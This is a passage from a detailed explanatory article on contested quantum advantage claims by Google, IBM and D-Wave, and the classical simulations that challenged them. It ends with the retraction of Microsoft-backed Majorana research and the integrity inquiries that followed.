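| Google's experiment, 2019 | Sycamore | 1 million strings | 200 seconds | Yes |
| Google's estimate, 2019 | Summit | The same | 10,000 years | No |
| IBM's estimate, 2019 | Summit and its disks | All 2^53 amplitudes | 2.55 days | No |
| Pan, Chen and Zhang's simulation, 2021 | 512 GPUs | 1 million strings | 15 hours | Yes |
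| Zhao and colleagues' simulation, 2024 | 1,432 GPUs | 3 million strings | 86.4 seconds | Yes |

A team in China finally beat Sycamore's time using 1,432 GPUs. Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (*Leapfrogging Sycamore*, 2024) produced three million independent strings in 86.4 seconds, compared with Sycamore's 600 seconds, and matched its score of 0.002. Many of the researchers work at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), which builds quantum computers that compete with Google's.

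They reached that score partly by exploiting the weakness in the formula. Their program computed rough probabilities for about three billion candidate strings and kept the three million it rated most likely. In a test with 30 qubits, this kind of selection raised the score about tenfold. Their simulation had a fidelity of only about 0.018%, less than a tenth of Sycamore's. Zhao and colleagues also claim to have beaten Google on energy use, but by their own figures the GPUs used 13.7 kilowatt-hours, compared with 4.3 for Sycamore.

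Google chose the score, so a simulation that matches it faster answers the claim as Google stated it. But the score tracks fidelity only loosely, as another shortcut shows. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (Kalai, Rinott and Shoham, 2023) describes a program by Gao and colleagues that treats the circuit as two disconnected halves. The program got 8% of Sycamore's score in 0.6 seconds on a single GPU.

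IBM's estimate made Google's 10,000-year figure implausible before the paper was in print, and Pan and colleagues' run later disproved it. Google's broader claim, that Sycamore did this task faster than any ordinary computer, held until 2024, when an ordinary computer first matched both its speed and its score with independent strings. The claim was bound to fail eventually, because the circuit stayed at 53 qubits while the methods and GPUs improved.

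### Kalai's questions about the data

These comparisons all assume that Google measured Sycamore's score properly, which the Israeli mathematician Gil Kalai doubted. He had predicted that noisy quantum devices could never show quantum supremacy, so Google's result, if correct, refuted his theory. He and his co-authors acknowledge that this may have biased him.

Kalai first complained that Google had never compared the full set of probabilities with theory on a small device, but it had done so in an earlier paper. He also argued that the team had to recalibrate the chip for each circuit. John Martinis, who led the hardware work, denied this. Aaronson called these objections "devoid of scientific interest or merit". Kalai then began a much more careful study with Yosef Rinott and Tomer Shoham. They analyzed the data for years and capped their spending on cloud computing at $2,000.

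Google released many of the strings and circuits with the paper, and between 2020 and 2022 it supplied more of them and many of the calculated amplitudes. It declined to share its full calibration system, which it said was proprietary, and it did not provide the error rates of individual two-qubit gates. Kalai and colleagues described the discussions as congenial and said Google had met most of their requests, though they thought most of the material should have come with the paper.

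One concern Kalai and colleagues raised was that the strings did not fit Google's simple model, in which each string comes either from the ideal distribution or from uniform noise. Google replied that its claim did not depend on this model. Kalai and colleagues had themselves found that the score holds up well when the model changes, so this objection does little to weaken the main result.

They were more troubled by how well Google could predict the score. Google's prediction multiplies the chances that each component works, and it usually came within 10% to 20% of the measured value. That is surprising if the components disturb one another, because the multiplication assumes independent errors. Google answered that it knew each error rate to within about 20% and that its estimates were as likely to be too high as too low, so the inaccuracies would mostly cancel. This reasoning gives an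 expected deviation of about 8.6% for a circuit with 53 qubits and 14 cycles.

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues tested that answer. They read the missing gate error rates off a colour-coded diagram in the *Nature* paper, repeated the multiplication and got different predictions from Google's. They also found large differences between two sets of readout data that Google had supplied. For one qubit, the chance of misreading a 0 as a 1 was 12.96% in one set and 0.44% in the other. Google had said in 2020 that its published predictions allowed for small drifts in the error rates, but this difference is much larger. Kalai and colleagues judged Google's results inconclusive even for 10 to 20 qubits.

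Kalai and colleagues' remaining concern was calibration. Besides adjusting the chip, Google adjusted its mathematical description of the gates to match the chip's behaviour. Without these corrections, the score falls to zero. The Google team says it derived them from tests on one and two qubits at a time, before running the full circuits. But it refined some of the settings a few days after the experiment, which came to light when a German laboratory got a lower score on a 39-qubit circuit using the older settings. Kalai and colleagues suspect that such tuning pushed the results towards the values Google expected.

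There is strong evidence against that suspicion. Google published strings from circuits that it could not simulate in 2019, so it could not have tuned the strings to get the right score. When Kalachev, Panteleev and Yung later simulated such circuits with faster methods, the scores agreed with Google's predictions. Kalai and colleagues themselves called this "very strong support" in their 2022 paper, and they also counted two similar experiments at USTC in Google's favour. The advances in simulation that overturned Google's 10,000-year estimate therefore also helped to confirm that Sycamore worked. Nobody has yet explained how Google predicted the scores so accurately, and publishing the individual gate error rates would do much to settle the question.

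Kalai and colleagues also proposed a blind test. Outsiders would write circuits that take months to simulate, Google would quickly return its strings, and the outsiders would calculate the score. Google agreed to this procedure for future experiments.

### Larger experiments and Quantum Echoes

Quantum processors grew, as Google had predicted. Less than two years after *Nature* published the Sycamore paper, USTC ran circuits with 56 qubits and 20 cycles. The team estimated in *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) that these would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to simulate as Sycamore's. It later ran circuits with 83 qubits and 32 cycles. In December 2024 Google announced that its 105-qubit Willow chip had taken under five minutes to complete a random-circuit task that would take a supercomputer 10 septillion years. This estimate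 has the same weakness as the 10,000-year estimate for Sycamore, because it depends on the best simulation method known at the time, but a new method would have to be vastly better to close the gap.

Random circuit sampling also has few uses, and its output is a set of bit strings that differ from run to run. Google's Quantum Echoes experiment, announced in October 2025, instead produces a number that another quantum computer could check. The chip runs a random circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures another qubit. The backward run would return the chip to its starting state if no qubit had been disturbed, so the result depends on how the disturbance spread through the other qubits. In the hardest version, the chip goes through this sequence twice. Google used 65 qubits and estimated that a supercomputer would need more than 13,000 times as long for comparable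 accuracy.

That ratio is much smaller than the 1.5 billion claimed for Sycamore, and Google compared the experiment with many classical methods instead of one. Some did well on the easier version, which has a single forward and backward run. One of them reproduced it for up to 40 qubits and could probably reach 95 with a realistic amount of computing. None of the methods could feasibly reproduce the version with two such runs on 65 qubits.

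Google had left out a method called belief propagation, which speeds up tensor networks by letting each part use a rough summary of its surroundings. Researchers had already used it to challenge advantage claims by IBM and D-Wave. Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*, tested it on smaller versions of the circuits. With moderate computing resources, it failed at 23 qubits. The method saves work by compressing the quantum state, but these circuits link the qubits so thoroughly that the state can barely be compressed. The same program gave accurate answers for up to 28 qubits when the team substituted gates that link the qubits only weakly, so a faulty program is unlikely to explain the failure.

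All five researchers work at Google or have a post there, but anyone can repeat their tests on an ordinary computer. The result is good evidence against belief propagation and similar methods that track the evolving state. It cannot exclude a different kind of method, and Google's 2019 estimate failed because of methods Google had not considered. In a March 2026 review, Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues listed Google's recent claims among those still under scrutiny (*Quantum Advantage*). They work at Multiverse Computing, which sells software built on tensor networks, so they have an interest in classical methods doing well.

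In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (Kalai, 2026), Kalai also maintains his view that quantum computers can never outperform ordinary ones. He conjectures that when two qubits are entangled, meaning that neither can be fully described on its own, some of their errors must affect both at once, even if the qubits never interacted directly. Standard theory allows engineers to make such joint errors much rarer. Kalai thinks existing devices could test the conjecture, although isolating this kind of error would be hard.

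## IBM and D-Wave claims answered by classical simulation, 2023 to 2026

In 2019 IBM used a better classical method to dispute Google's claim of quantum supremacy, and other researchers later disputed IBM's own claim in the same way. In June 2023 IBM reported in *Nature* that its 127-qubit Eagle processor had accurately simulated a simplified magnet too large for brute-force calculation on an ordinary computer. It called the result evidence for the "utility" of quantum computers that still make errors. This was a more modest claim than quantum supremacy, and IBM gave no headline estimate of how many years a classical computer would need.

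Eagle simulated the kicked Ising model, in which each qubit represents a tiny magnet that interacts with its neighbours, and pulses of magnetic field repeatedly tip all the magnets at once. Kshetrimayum and colleagues write that IBM fixed the interaction at one strength mainly to simplify the experiment. To correct for errors, IBM ran the circuits with extra noise, measured how the answers changed and extended the trend back to zero noise. On the hardest circuits, the classical approximations that IBM tried became unreliable, so Eagle's answers seemed the best available.

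Before the end of the month, Joseph Tindall and colleagues at the Flatiron Institute in New York posted a classical simulation that was more accurate than Eagle. Two researchers at the California Institute of Technology posted another, which ran on a single core of a laptop and agreed well with Eagle's corrected results. The simulations supported IBM's measurements but also showed that a quantum computer wasn't needed to get them.

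### Tensor networks and belief propagation

Tindall's group used a tensor network, a method used in many of the simulations in these disputes. Their network has a small table of numbers for each qubit, whereas Pan and colleagues' simulation of Sycamore had one for each gate. Links connect the tables of neighbouring qubits, and multiplying the tables together along these links gives the amplitudes. The size of a link, called its bond dimension, limits how much entanglement the qubits on either side can share. A bond dimension of 1 allows none, and larger ones can approximate the true state more closely.

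In a square grid of 64 qubits with a bond dimension of 32, each qubit has up to four neighbours and two possible values, so its table holds at most 32⁴ × 2, or about 2.1 million, numbers. The whole network needs at most 134 million numbers, which fit easily on a laptop, whereas the full state has 18 quintillion amplitudes.

Computing an answer from the network is harder than storing the network, because the program has to multiply all the tables together. If the tables form a chain, known as a matrix product state, the work grows with the cube of the bond dimension. On a square grid it can grow with the thirteenth power, so doubling the bond dimension multiplies the work by 8,192 instead of 8. Researchers can thread a chain back and forth across a grid, but then some neighbouring qubits are far apart on the chain, and the bond dimension has to grow exponentially with the width of the grid.

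Belief propagation avoids most of this work. For each link, the program keeps a small table summarising the part of the network beyond it, and it updates each table from the neighbouring ones until they stop changing. The answer is exact if the network branches like a tree. In a network with loops, a qubit's influence can travel round a loop and be counted again as new information, and short loops cause the worst errors. Eagle suited the method because its shortest loops contain 12 qubits.

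### D-Wave's million years

D-Wave's main machines are quantum annealers. An annealer starts with a strong magnetic field acting on every qubit, then weakens the field while strengthening the couplings between chosen pairs, rather than running a sequence of gates. D-Wave and its academic collaborators used one to simulate spin glasses, magnets whose random couplings pull in conflicting directions. They posted *Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation* as a preprint in 2024 and published it in *Science* in March 2025.

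In its press release *Beyond Classical*, D-Wave announced "quantum computational supremacy on a useful, real-world problem". It said that its annealer had done in minutes what would take a supercomputer nearly a million years and more electricity than the world uses in a year. The estimate was for the largest problems in the paper and assumed matrix product states running on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge. Like Google's 10,000-year estimate, it applied to one classical method. D-Wave had tried others, including two-dimensional tensor networks and neural networks, and found that they did not match the annealer.

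The experiment's problems used up to 567 qubits, arranged in square, diamond or cubic lattices, or in a biclique, in which everything in one half connects to everything in the other. The biclique and one of the two cubic types had a pair of qubits at each site. The couplings took either finely graded values between −1 and 1 or only the two extremes. Correlations spread faster with only the extremes. Each anneal lasted 7 to 40 nanoseconds.

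The main measure of accuracy was the correlation error. The correlation c between two qubits runs from −1, if they always end up opposite, to 1, if they always match. With a trusted reference value r for each pair, the error is

ε = √[ Σ(c − r)² / Σr² ]

where both sums run over all pairs. If every correlation were 5% too small, for example, the error would be 0.05. The reference values came from matrix product states with very large bond dimensions, which were feasible only for small problems, such as an 8 × 8 square lattice.

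### The Flatiron and EPFL simulations

Two groups had posted classical simulations by the time *Science* published D-Wave's paper. In *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, the Flatiron group (Tindall, Mello and colleagues, 2025) used tensor networks with the same shape as the lattices they simulated. D-Wave's team had compressed its two-dimensional networks heavily during the anneal. The Flatiron group used belief propagation to keep a larger bond dimension until the end, then corrected for loops when calculating the correlations.

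On 8 × 8 square lattices rolled into cylinders, the Flatiron simulation had a lower error than the annealer, even for 20-nanosecond anneals. It was also more accurate on diamond lattices of up to 50 qubits and about equally accurate on cubic lattices of up to 54. The simulation used ordinary hardware, with an Intel server processor for the anneal and an Nvidia workstation graphics card for timing the correlations. On cylinders of up to 18 × 18 qubits, which are too large for a reference calculation, the group checked how quickly order spreads as the anneal gets slower and found the rate physicists expected.

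In *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*, Mauron and Carleo (2025) of the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) used variational Monte Carlo instead. They wrote the quantum state as a formula with adjustable numbers, mainly for pairs and groups of four qubits, and used random samples to update those numbers as the anneal progressed. On diamond lattices of up to 128 qubits, they simulated only 7-nanosecond anneals, which took a few days on up to four GPUs. They estimated that the error was below 7%. Above 50 qubits they had no reference values, so they inferred the error from how closely the formula followed the equations of motion, assuming that the linear relation between the two on smaller lattices still held.

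Mauron and Carleo also extrapolated how long a matrix product state simulation would take at D-Wave's largest size and got 10³⁵ years on Frontier. They considered only one lattice and the shortest anneal, so their figure and D-Wave's million years are for different tasks. A gap of 29 orders of magnitude is still a good reason not to take either number literally. A similar extrapolation for their own method gave a few hours on Frontier. They acknowledged that the annealer was faster overall for anyone willing to accept its errors.

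### D-Wave's reply

King, Nocera and colleagues (2025), who included D-Wave employees and many of the original paper's academic authors, replied in April. They called the Flatiron simulations impressive and agreed that some had lower errors than the annealer. But they argued that the work had narrowed D-Wave's claim without overturning it, because Tindall's group had not

- attempted the biclique problems;
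- simulated the largest three-dimensional lattices;
- used the harder couplings of −1 and 1;
- covered the longest anneals; or
- produced samples of complete output states, or quantities that depend on four qubits at a time.

They also pointed out that they had never claimed square lattices were beyond classical computers. They added that Mauron and Carleo had simulated only the sparsest lattice at the shortest time, and that a curve would have fitted the pair's data as well as a straight line did.

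King and colleagues estimated how long the Flatiron method would take to compute the four-qubit quantities. The method took 15.5 seconds of processor time for each pair correlation on a 50-qubit diamond lattice. A 567-qubit lattice has about 4.3 billion groups of four qubits, and D-Wave had averaged over 300 random lattices. At 15.5 seconds per group, that is about 630,000 processor-years, though King and colleagues allowed that sampling might be faster. Frontier has about 600,000 processor cores, so the estimate suggests roughly one year on the whole machine, far less than a million years. But it leaves out the extra processor time each group would need on a larger lattice, and it assumes that the method would stay accurate.

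In August 2025, Nocera, Raymond and colleagues published *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor*, which used D-Wave's annealer as the reference for judging tensor networks. D-Wave later cited this work as proof that belief propagation fails for strongly coupled cubic and diamond lattices. The test is useful on problems where the annealer has already passed independent checks. On other problems, a disagreement cannot establish which method is wrong, and critics dispute the annealer's accuracy on large problems.

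*Science* published the Flatiron paper in May 2026, with new results for large diamond lattices. Tindall and colleagues calculated all 18,336 pair correlations on a 192-qubit lattice and found that they changed by only about 2% when the team doubled the bond dimension and made the loop corrections more thorough. They also simulated lattices of up to 900 qubits, and their internal error measures levelled off as the lattices grew. This is good evidence that the method scales on diamond lattices, although there are no independent results to check it against at those sizes.

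D-Wave (2026) responded on 26 May with a statement titled "D-Wave's Quantum Supremacy Result Stands", which it also filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The company said that the large diamond lattices were the only major change and that its criticisms from a year earlier still applied. Its chief executive, Alan Baratz, said that anyone claiming to have overturned the result would have to reproduce "the full scope of our demonstration".

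By Baratz's test, D-Wave's claim stands if even one of its problems remains out of reach of classical simulation, because the annealer has then still done something no classical computer has. The press release is harder to defend. Its million-year figure assumed a classical method that is no longer the best one for several of the lattices, so it doesn't measure the annealer's lead over current methods. The company had also promoted the result as a simulation of magnetic materials, but one of the two cases it now stressed was the biclique, whose long-range connections no ordinary crystal has.

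### The biclique problems and a flaw in D-Wave's comparison

The next month, Dries Sels, who co-wrote the Flatiron paper, simulated the biclique classically in *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses* (Sels, 2026). He replaced each qubit with a classical spinning arrow, started the arrows in random directions that mimic quantum uncertainty, and averaged over many runs. Each qubit in a biclique has so many connections that it responds mostly to the combined pull of the others, which makes this crude approximation fairly accurate. On graphs of up to 16 qubits, the amount of order varied from one random problem to the next, and the simulated variations had a correlation above 99% with the exact ones, falling by a few per cent for long anneals. The agreement improved as the graphs grew.

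Sels calculated the four-qubit quantity that D-Wave had emphasized, for graphs of up to 64 qubits and anneals of up to 40 nanoseconds. The calculation gave a growth exponent of 5.96, compared with the theoretical value of 6. Sels used single qubits where D-Wave had pairs, arguing that the pairs were a feature of D-Wave's hardware and easy to add. The simulation reproduces the overall statistics with very little computation, but it is an approximation and does not give the exact quantum state for any individual problem.

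In September, Roeland Wiersema, a co-author of D-Wave's *Science* paper who now works at the Flatiron Institute, tested the company's claim more directly. In *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (2026), he improved on the EPFL method and applied it to square, diamond, paired cubic and biclique problems, with anneals of 7 and 20 nanoseconds. Where reference values existed, the simulation's errors were about the same as the annealer's, though the cubic lattice was the most difficult. On a 72-qubit biclique with no reference, the simulation and the annealer differed by about 7.6%.

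Wiersema's most demanding run took 109 hours on eight GPUs, while the annealer needs seconds. The computation also grows with the sixth power of the number of qubits, so going from 72 qubits to 567 would multiply it by about 240,000. Wiersema considered the largest problems still out of reach for this implementation, and he did not test the −1 and 1 couplings. He also settled part of the argument over Mauron and Carleo's linear relation between an internal measure and the true error. The relation held for diamond lattices at 7 nanoseconds, as they had found. On a 54-qubit cubic lattice, however, the internal measure improved while the true error got worse, which confirmed King and colleagues' warning against relying on the relation elsewhere.

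Wiersema thanked two other physicists for finding a flaw in earlier simulations in D-Wave's paper. D-Wave's team had reported that a neural network could not match the annealer on an 8 × 8 square lattice. In July 2026, Krinitsin, Alert and colleagues showed in *Comment on "Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation"* that much of the network's apparent error was sampling noise. D-Wave's team had estimated each correlation from a million samples, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.001. Correlations between distant qubits are often smaller than that, so the estimates for those pairs were mostly noise, and the error formula included that noise in the network's error.

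Krinitsin and colleagues repeated the simulation with different numbers of samples and calculated that, without sampling noise, its error would be lower than the annealer's. The annealer's correlations also came from a million samples, so a fully even comparison would correct both. The reanalysis covers one random problem on the easiest lattice, with anneals of at most 7 nanoseconds, and the million-year estimate did not depend on neural networks. Still, the flaw had made a competing method look worse than it was in a peer-reviewed *Science* paper.

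Together, the simulations described here cover the following parts of D-Wave's experiment:

| Part of the experiment | Reproduced classically | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattices | Pair correlations at 8 × 8, more accurately than the annealer; growth of order at up to 18 × 18 | Four-qubit quantities |
| Diamond lattices | Pair correlations, checked against references at up to 50 qubits; larger runs without references | Four-qubit quantities |
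| Cubic lattices with paired qubits | Pair correlations at up to 54 qubits, about as accurately as the annealer | Larger lattices |
| Cubic lattices with single qubits | Nothing | Everything |
| Biclique | Pair correlations at up to 72 qubits; approximate four-qubit quantities at up to 64, without pairing | Four-qubit quantities with pairing |
| Couplings of only −1 and 1 | Nothing | Everything |
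| Anneals longer than 20 nanoseconds | Approximate overall statistics for the biclique | All other lattices |

### The Quantum Advantage Tracker

In November 2025 IBM, the Flatiron Institute and two quantum software companies, Algorithmiq and BlueQubit, launched the Quantum Advantage Tracker, an open website where researchers can argue about such claims by comparing quantum and classical results on the same problems. It accepts three kinds of problem: those that require estimating a physical quantity, those that require finding a lowest-energy state or similar optimum, and those whose answers an ordinary computer can check.

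Each entry lists a specific problem, such as a circuit, along with the result, method, machine and running time. Anyone can contest an entry by submitting a better result for the same problem, and the site then shows both. Researchers from the participating organisations also review entries. The site had 30 submissions within a few months, according to IBM's early 2026 blog post *Quantum Advantage Tracker*.

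One exchange began with BlueQubit's peaked circuits. These look random, but their designer makes one output string much more likely than the rest. The designer knows this string in advance, so anyone can check whether a computer has found it. In October 2025 BlueQubit reported that a Quantinuum machine had found the string in about two hours, and estimated that its own classical method would need 3.2 million years. BlueQubit submitted the result to the tracker shortly after the launch.

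In November BlueQubit and IBM ran versions with about 4,000 two-qubit gates on an IBM processor, and the processor began to outperform BlueQubit's classical methods. Within days, IBM researchers had a classical method that beat the processor. In December the processor solved versions with 5,000 gates in under 12 minutes, compared with an estimated four months for BlueQubit's classical methods. By February 2026 new classical methods were solving BlueQubit's problems in anywhere from a few seconds to an hour, faster than either quantum machine. *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes one of these methods, but cautions that it works on these particular circuits and that harder ones may exist.

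The 3.2-million-year estimate lasted about four months. IBM runs quantum computers and helped found the tracker, so it has an interest in which results look impressive there, but in this case its own staff helped show that its hardware had no advantage.

### IBM's three claims of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 IBM announced three demonstrations of quantum advantage and invited others to test them on the tracker. In the first, IBM and the University of Chicago tried to solve a problem Google faced in 2019, when nobody could directly check the output of the hardest circuits.

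Their method, doped Clifford sampling, starts with a circuit made of Clifford gates, which ordinary computers can simulate efficiently however many qubits there are. Extra qubits check for errors, and the team discards any run in which they detect one. The team can then measure the fidelity of this easy circuit directly. To make the circuit hard to simulate, the team adds non-Clifford T gates only where they do not disturb the error checks, which lets it use the earlier measurement to guarantee a minimum fidelity for the hard circuit. The first version had 70 qubits and 468 T gates and produced 2,051 samples in 16.1 minutes, with a fidelity of at least 0.284, compared with about 0.002 for Sycamore's hardest circuits.

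Manabe, Gu and Pan answered in August with *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (2026). Feng Pan had also helped to simulate Sycamore in 2021. IBM's 70 qubits formed a line with open ends, so the team treated the circuit as a flat tensor network and worked along the line from end to end instead of forwards in time. The largest table then had 2³⁵ entries, compared with 2⁴³ in IBM's search, and the number of T gates made no difference. In 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs, the team calculated the exact probability of every string IBM had published.

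Manabe and colleagues estimated that producing strings to match IBM's samples, as opposed to checking them, would take 10.6 minutes, but they did not run this version. A classical program only has to match the hardware's fidelity of 0.284, so it needs to calculate about 583 good samples and can fill in the rest at random. In another 2026 claim, an IBM processor took 166 seconds to simulate electrons moving along a chain. *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models'* (2026) reports a classical simulation that beat that time, also using a method that works across a chain of sites.

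IBM and Chicago then joined the ends of the line into a ring, which made Manabe and colleagues' method impractical. IBM and Chicago's revised paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), describes a circuit with 64 qubits and 314 T gates, run with a fidelity of at least 0.349. Their claim stood until November, when Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, produced the same number of samples on eight GPUs in 864 seconds, compared with 870 seconds on IBM's processor. Qiu and Qing's team guaranteed a fidelity of at least 0.908, using checks fixed before the run.

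Qiu and colleagues traced the weakness to the error checks. A T gate almost anywhere early in the circuit would disturb a check, so 278 of the 314 T gates are in the last ten of 73 layers and only one is in the first 50. Late T gates make classical simulation only slightly harder, because they don't have time to affect many other qubits. The group also simulated an earlier 70-qubit circuit from this series, which had no T gates but an unusual final measurement. IBM's team had estimated that classical simulation would take up to 10²⁵ seconds, about 300 million billion years. The GPUs took 21 minutes, compared with 32.5 minutes for the quantum processor.

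Within a week of Qiu and colleagues' submission, the IBM team posted a new 64-qubit circuit with 35 T gates in its first half. The largest table in Qiu and colleagues' classical method would need about 2⁶¹ entries for this circuit, far more than the roughly 2⁴⁰ their program can handle. The tradeoff is that the new circuit has 7 check qubits instead of 12 and a guaranteed fidelity of only 0.162. Qiu and colleagues had not broken this circuit when they published. So far, the classical work has supported IBM's fidelity claims, because the exact probabilities gave scores consistent with IBM's guarantees. It has also shown that three of IBM's circuits were easier to simulate than the IBM team thought.

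The second July claim came from the software company Qedma, with BlueQubit and the Japanese research institute RIKEN. They simulated how a system of up to 74 qubits responds to repeated pulses and saw long-lasting oscillations that two classical methods had missed on one of the world's largest supercomputers. In *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (2026), the 51-qubit results agree with classical calculations for about 11 pulses, which is as far as those calculations are reliable. A rigorous method of correcting errors remained practical up to 16 pulses. Beyond that, the team used a less certain extrapolation method, though a partial repeat on a Quantinuum machine gave matching values.

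Algorithmiq made the third claim, about how a small disturbance spreads through 56 qubits, which is similar to the question in Google's Quantum Echoes experiment. According to IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, methods from at least three classical groups disagreed with one another and with the quantum result. This disagreement shows that most of the classical answers are wrong, but it doesn't show that the quantum one is right. Algorithmiq has better evidence in the consistent answers it got from effectively five quantum computers with different noise patterns, although it used the same error correction method on all of them. Neither Qedma's claim nor Algorithmiq's appears to have drawn a published classical reply by early December 2026, but only four months had passed, and much of the early effort went into the doped Clifford circuits.

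## Microsoft's Majorana claims and the demand for raw data

Critics of IBM and D-Wave could run their own simulations of the disputed tasks. Microsoft's claims about its quantum hardware are harder to check because they concern the behaviour of electrons in a few tiny wires that only the company and its partners have. Critics have worked mainly from the company's measurements, so their scrutiny has depended heavily on which measurements they could see.

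Microsoft wants to build qubits from Majorana zero modes, unusual electron states that theorists expect at the two ends of a very thin semiconductor wire coated with a superconductor. Each mode behaves like half an electron. The pair can hold one electron or none, so the number of electrons in the wire is either odd or even. This parity can store information. Because the two ends share the electron, a disturbance at one end cannot easily change the parity, so the qubit should have far fewer errors than existing types. The protection also requires a superconducting gap, a range of energies in which the wire has no other states for stray electrons to occupy.

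### The 2018 paper

In 2012, Leo Kouwenhoven's group at Delft University of Technology, which Microsoft helped to fund, reported the first signs of Majorana modes. The main sign was a peak, at zero voltage, in a wire's conductance (how easily current flows through it). In theory the peak should reach exactly 2e²/h, where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant. For the next five years, every group measured much lower peaks.

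A peak of the predicted height is not enough to show a Majorana, because ordinary states called Andreev bound states also produce peaks, and one may reach that height by chance. A Majorana peak should stay at that height when researchers slightly change the magnetic field, the density of electrons in the wire or the barrier at its end. *Quantized Majorana conductance* (Zhang et al., 2017), published in *Nature* in 2018, reported such a plateau. Kouwenhoven, by then a Microsoft employee, led the work. The team had made more than 60 devices, studied 11 in detail and found two that behaved roughly as hoped.

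In its press release, the university called the result "a definite proof for Majorana existence". Soon afterwards, Microsoft director Julie Love promised a commercial quantum computer "within five years" in comments to the BBC, according to Gizmodo's *How Microsoft's Quantum Boast Went Bust*.

Sergey Frolov of the University of Pittsburgh and Vincent Mourik, then at the University of New South Wales, had both worked in Kouwenhoven's group. Frolov still did the same kind of experiment, so he was also a competitor. They could not reproduce the result, and in October 2019 they asked for the raw data, according to Quanta Magazine's *Major Quantum Computing Strategy Suffers Serious Setbacks*. Mourik and Frolov (2021) write in *Data manipulation and omission in 'Quantized Majorana conductance'* that one of the original paper's authors sent them a file of notebook-quality data on 24 November. They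 found that some of the published data had been cut and rejoined, and that the paper had left out whole data sets that contradicted it.

The Delft team posted the data behind its figures in February 2020 as *Raw and processed data of the paper* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020). These data were of limited use to critics, because the main problem lay in measurements that the team had left out of the figures. *Nature* published a warning about the paper on 29 April, and Delft asked four outside physicists to examine the full data.

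### What the fuller data showed

The four physicists published their findings in March 2021 (Brouwer, Ensslin and colleagues, *Nature paper "Quantized Majorana conductance" Report from independent experts*). They focused on the device behind the paper's central claim. The table gives conductance in units of 2e²/h, so the predicted value is 1.

| What the team varied | What the paper showed | What the fuller data showed |
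|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | Conductance stays near 1 over a range of fields | Most scans rise to a single maximum, between about 0.8 and 1.3, and then fall |
| Voltage controlling the barrier at the wire's end | A wide plateau at 1 | Artefacts had roughly doubled the plateau's width, and a nearby setting gave a similar one at about 1.25 |
| Voltage controlling the electron density | Conductance levels off at 1 | The team had cut one scan where it crossed 1; beyond the cut, it rose to 1.7 |

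The artefacts were charge jumps, in which a charge trapped near the wire moves and abruptly changes the device's settings. For the magnetic-field figure, the team had five scans in which the conductance reached 1. It published the only one in which a charge jump brought the conductance back to 1 after it had started to fall, which made a peak look like a plateau. The team had also removed a short stretch of data from the barrier scan and closed the gap without telling readers. This cut damaged the paper's case far less than the omitted scans did, and Brouwer and colleagues agreed with the team that it barely affected the interpretation.

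Brouwer and colleagues found no evidence of fabrication or intent to deceive, and concluded that the authors had "fooled themselves". The authors had adjusted each promising device until the peak height was about 1, then looked for stability near that setting. Any plateau they found this way was bound to be at about 1, because they had not searched at other heights.

A calibration error provides the best evidence for this explanation. When the Delft team rebuilt its equipment, it found that the true conductance values were 8% higher than it had reported, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) write in *Retraction Note*. The plateau had therefore never been at the predicted height, and the team had found it by searching where its instruments wrongly showed the predicted value of 1.

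The authors told Brouwer and colleagues that they had naturally chosen their best data, that *Nature* allowed little space for subtleties and that they had not intentionally hidden anything. Kouwenhoven still saw a plateau in one scan where the experts did not. The authors nevertheless retracted the paper on 8 March 2021 and apologised for "insufficient scientific rigour".

Even a real plateau would not have proved that the wire contained Majorana modes. In January 2021 Frolov's team had published an experiment in *Nature Physics* that produced a plateau from a different electron effect. In *We cannot believe we overlooked these Majorana discoveries*, Frolov and Mourik (2022) announced two "breakthrough" discoveries in their own measurements from 2011 and 2012. The paper reads as a parody and suggests how easily a researcher who knows what to look for can find it in old data.

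### The inquiries and the other papers

Delft's integrity committee concluded that the researchers had violated scientific integrity. Kouwenhoven and the paper's first author, Hao Zhang, disputed the university's initial judgment before LOWI, the Dutch national body for research integrity. LOWI found no violation, because the two had not set out to mislead, but it held that they had breached principles of honesty, transparency and responsibility, according to *LOWI* in Delta, the university's newspaper. In June 2022, the university made its final judgment that they had been partly negligent and partly culpably negligent. Kouwenhoven had by then admitted to "a culpable confirmation bias", according to Delta's *Leo Kouwenhoven*.

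Microsoft ended its partnership with Kouwenhoven that spring. It said he left because it had changed its approach to quantum computing, according to Delta's *Kouwenhoven departs, Microsoft presents Majoranas*. Delft named him a University Professor in 2024.

Challenges to related papers had mixed results:

- *Nature* retracted a second paper, from 2017, in April 2022. Its authors had disclosed several of the problems themselves a year earlier. The university cleared Kouwenhoven and found another researcher negligent, according to QuTech's *Timeline retracted Majorana papers*, published by Delft's quantum research institute.
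- *Science* attached a warning in 2021 to a 2020 paper from a Microsoft-backed group in Copenhagen. An expert panel found shortcomings but no misconduct, as Retraction Watch's *Science 'Majorana' particle paper earns another editor's note* (2024) reports. In 2025 *Science* replaced the warning with a 20-page correction, according to Scientific American. Frolov still wanted a retraction, while the co-author Charles Marcus welcomed the decision but regretted that the dispute had taken four years (Digital Watch, *Science removes concern from Microsoft quantum paper*).
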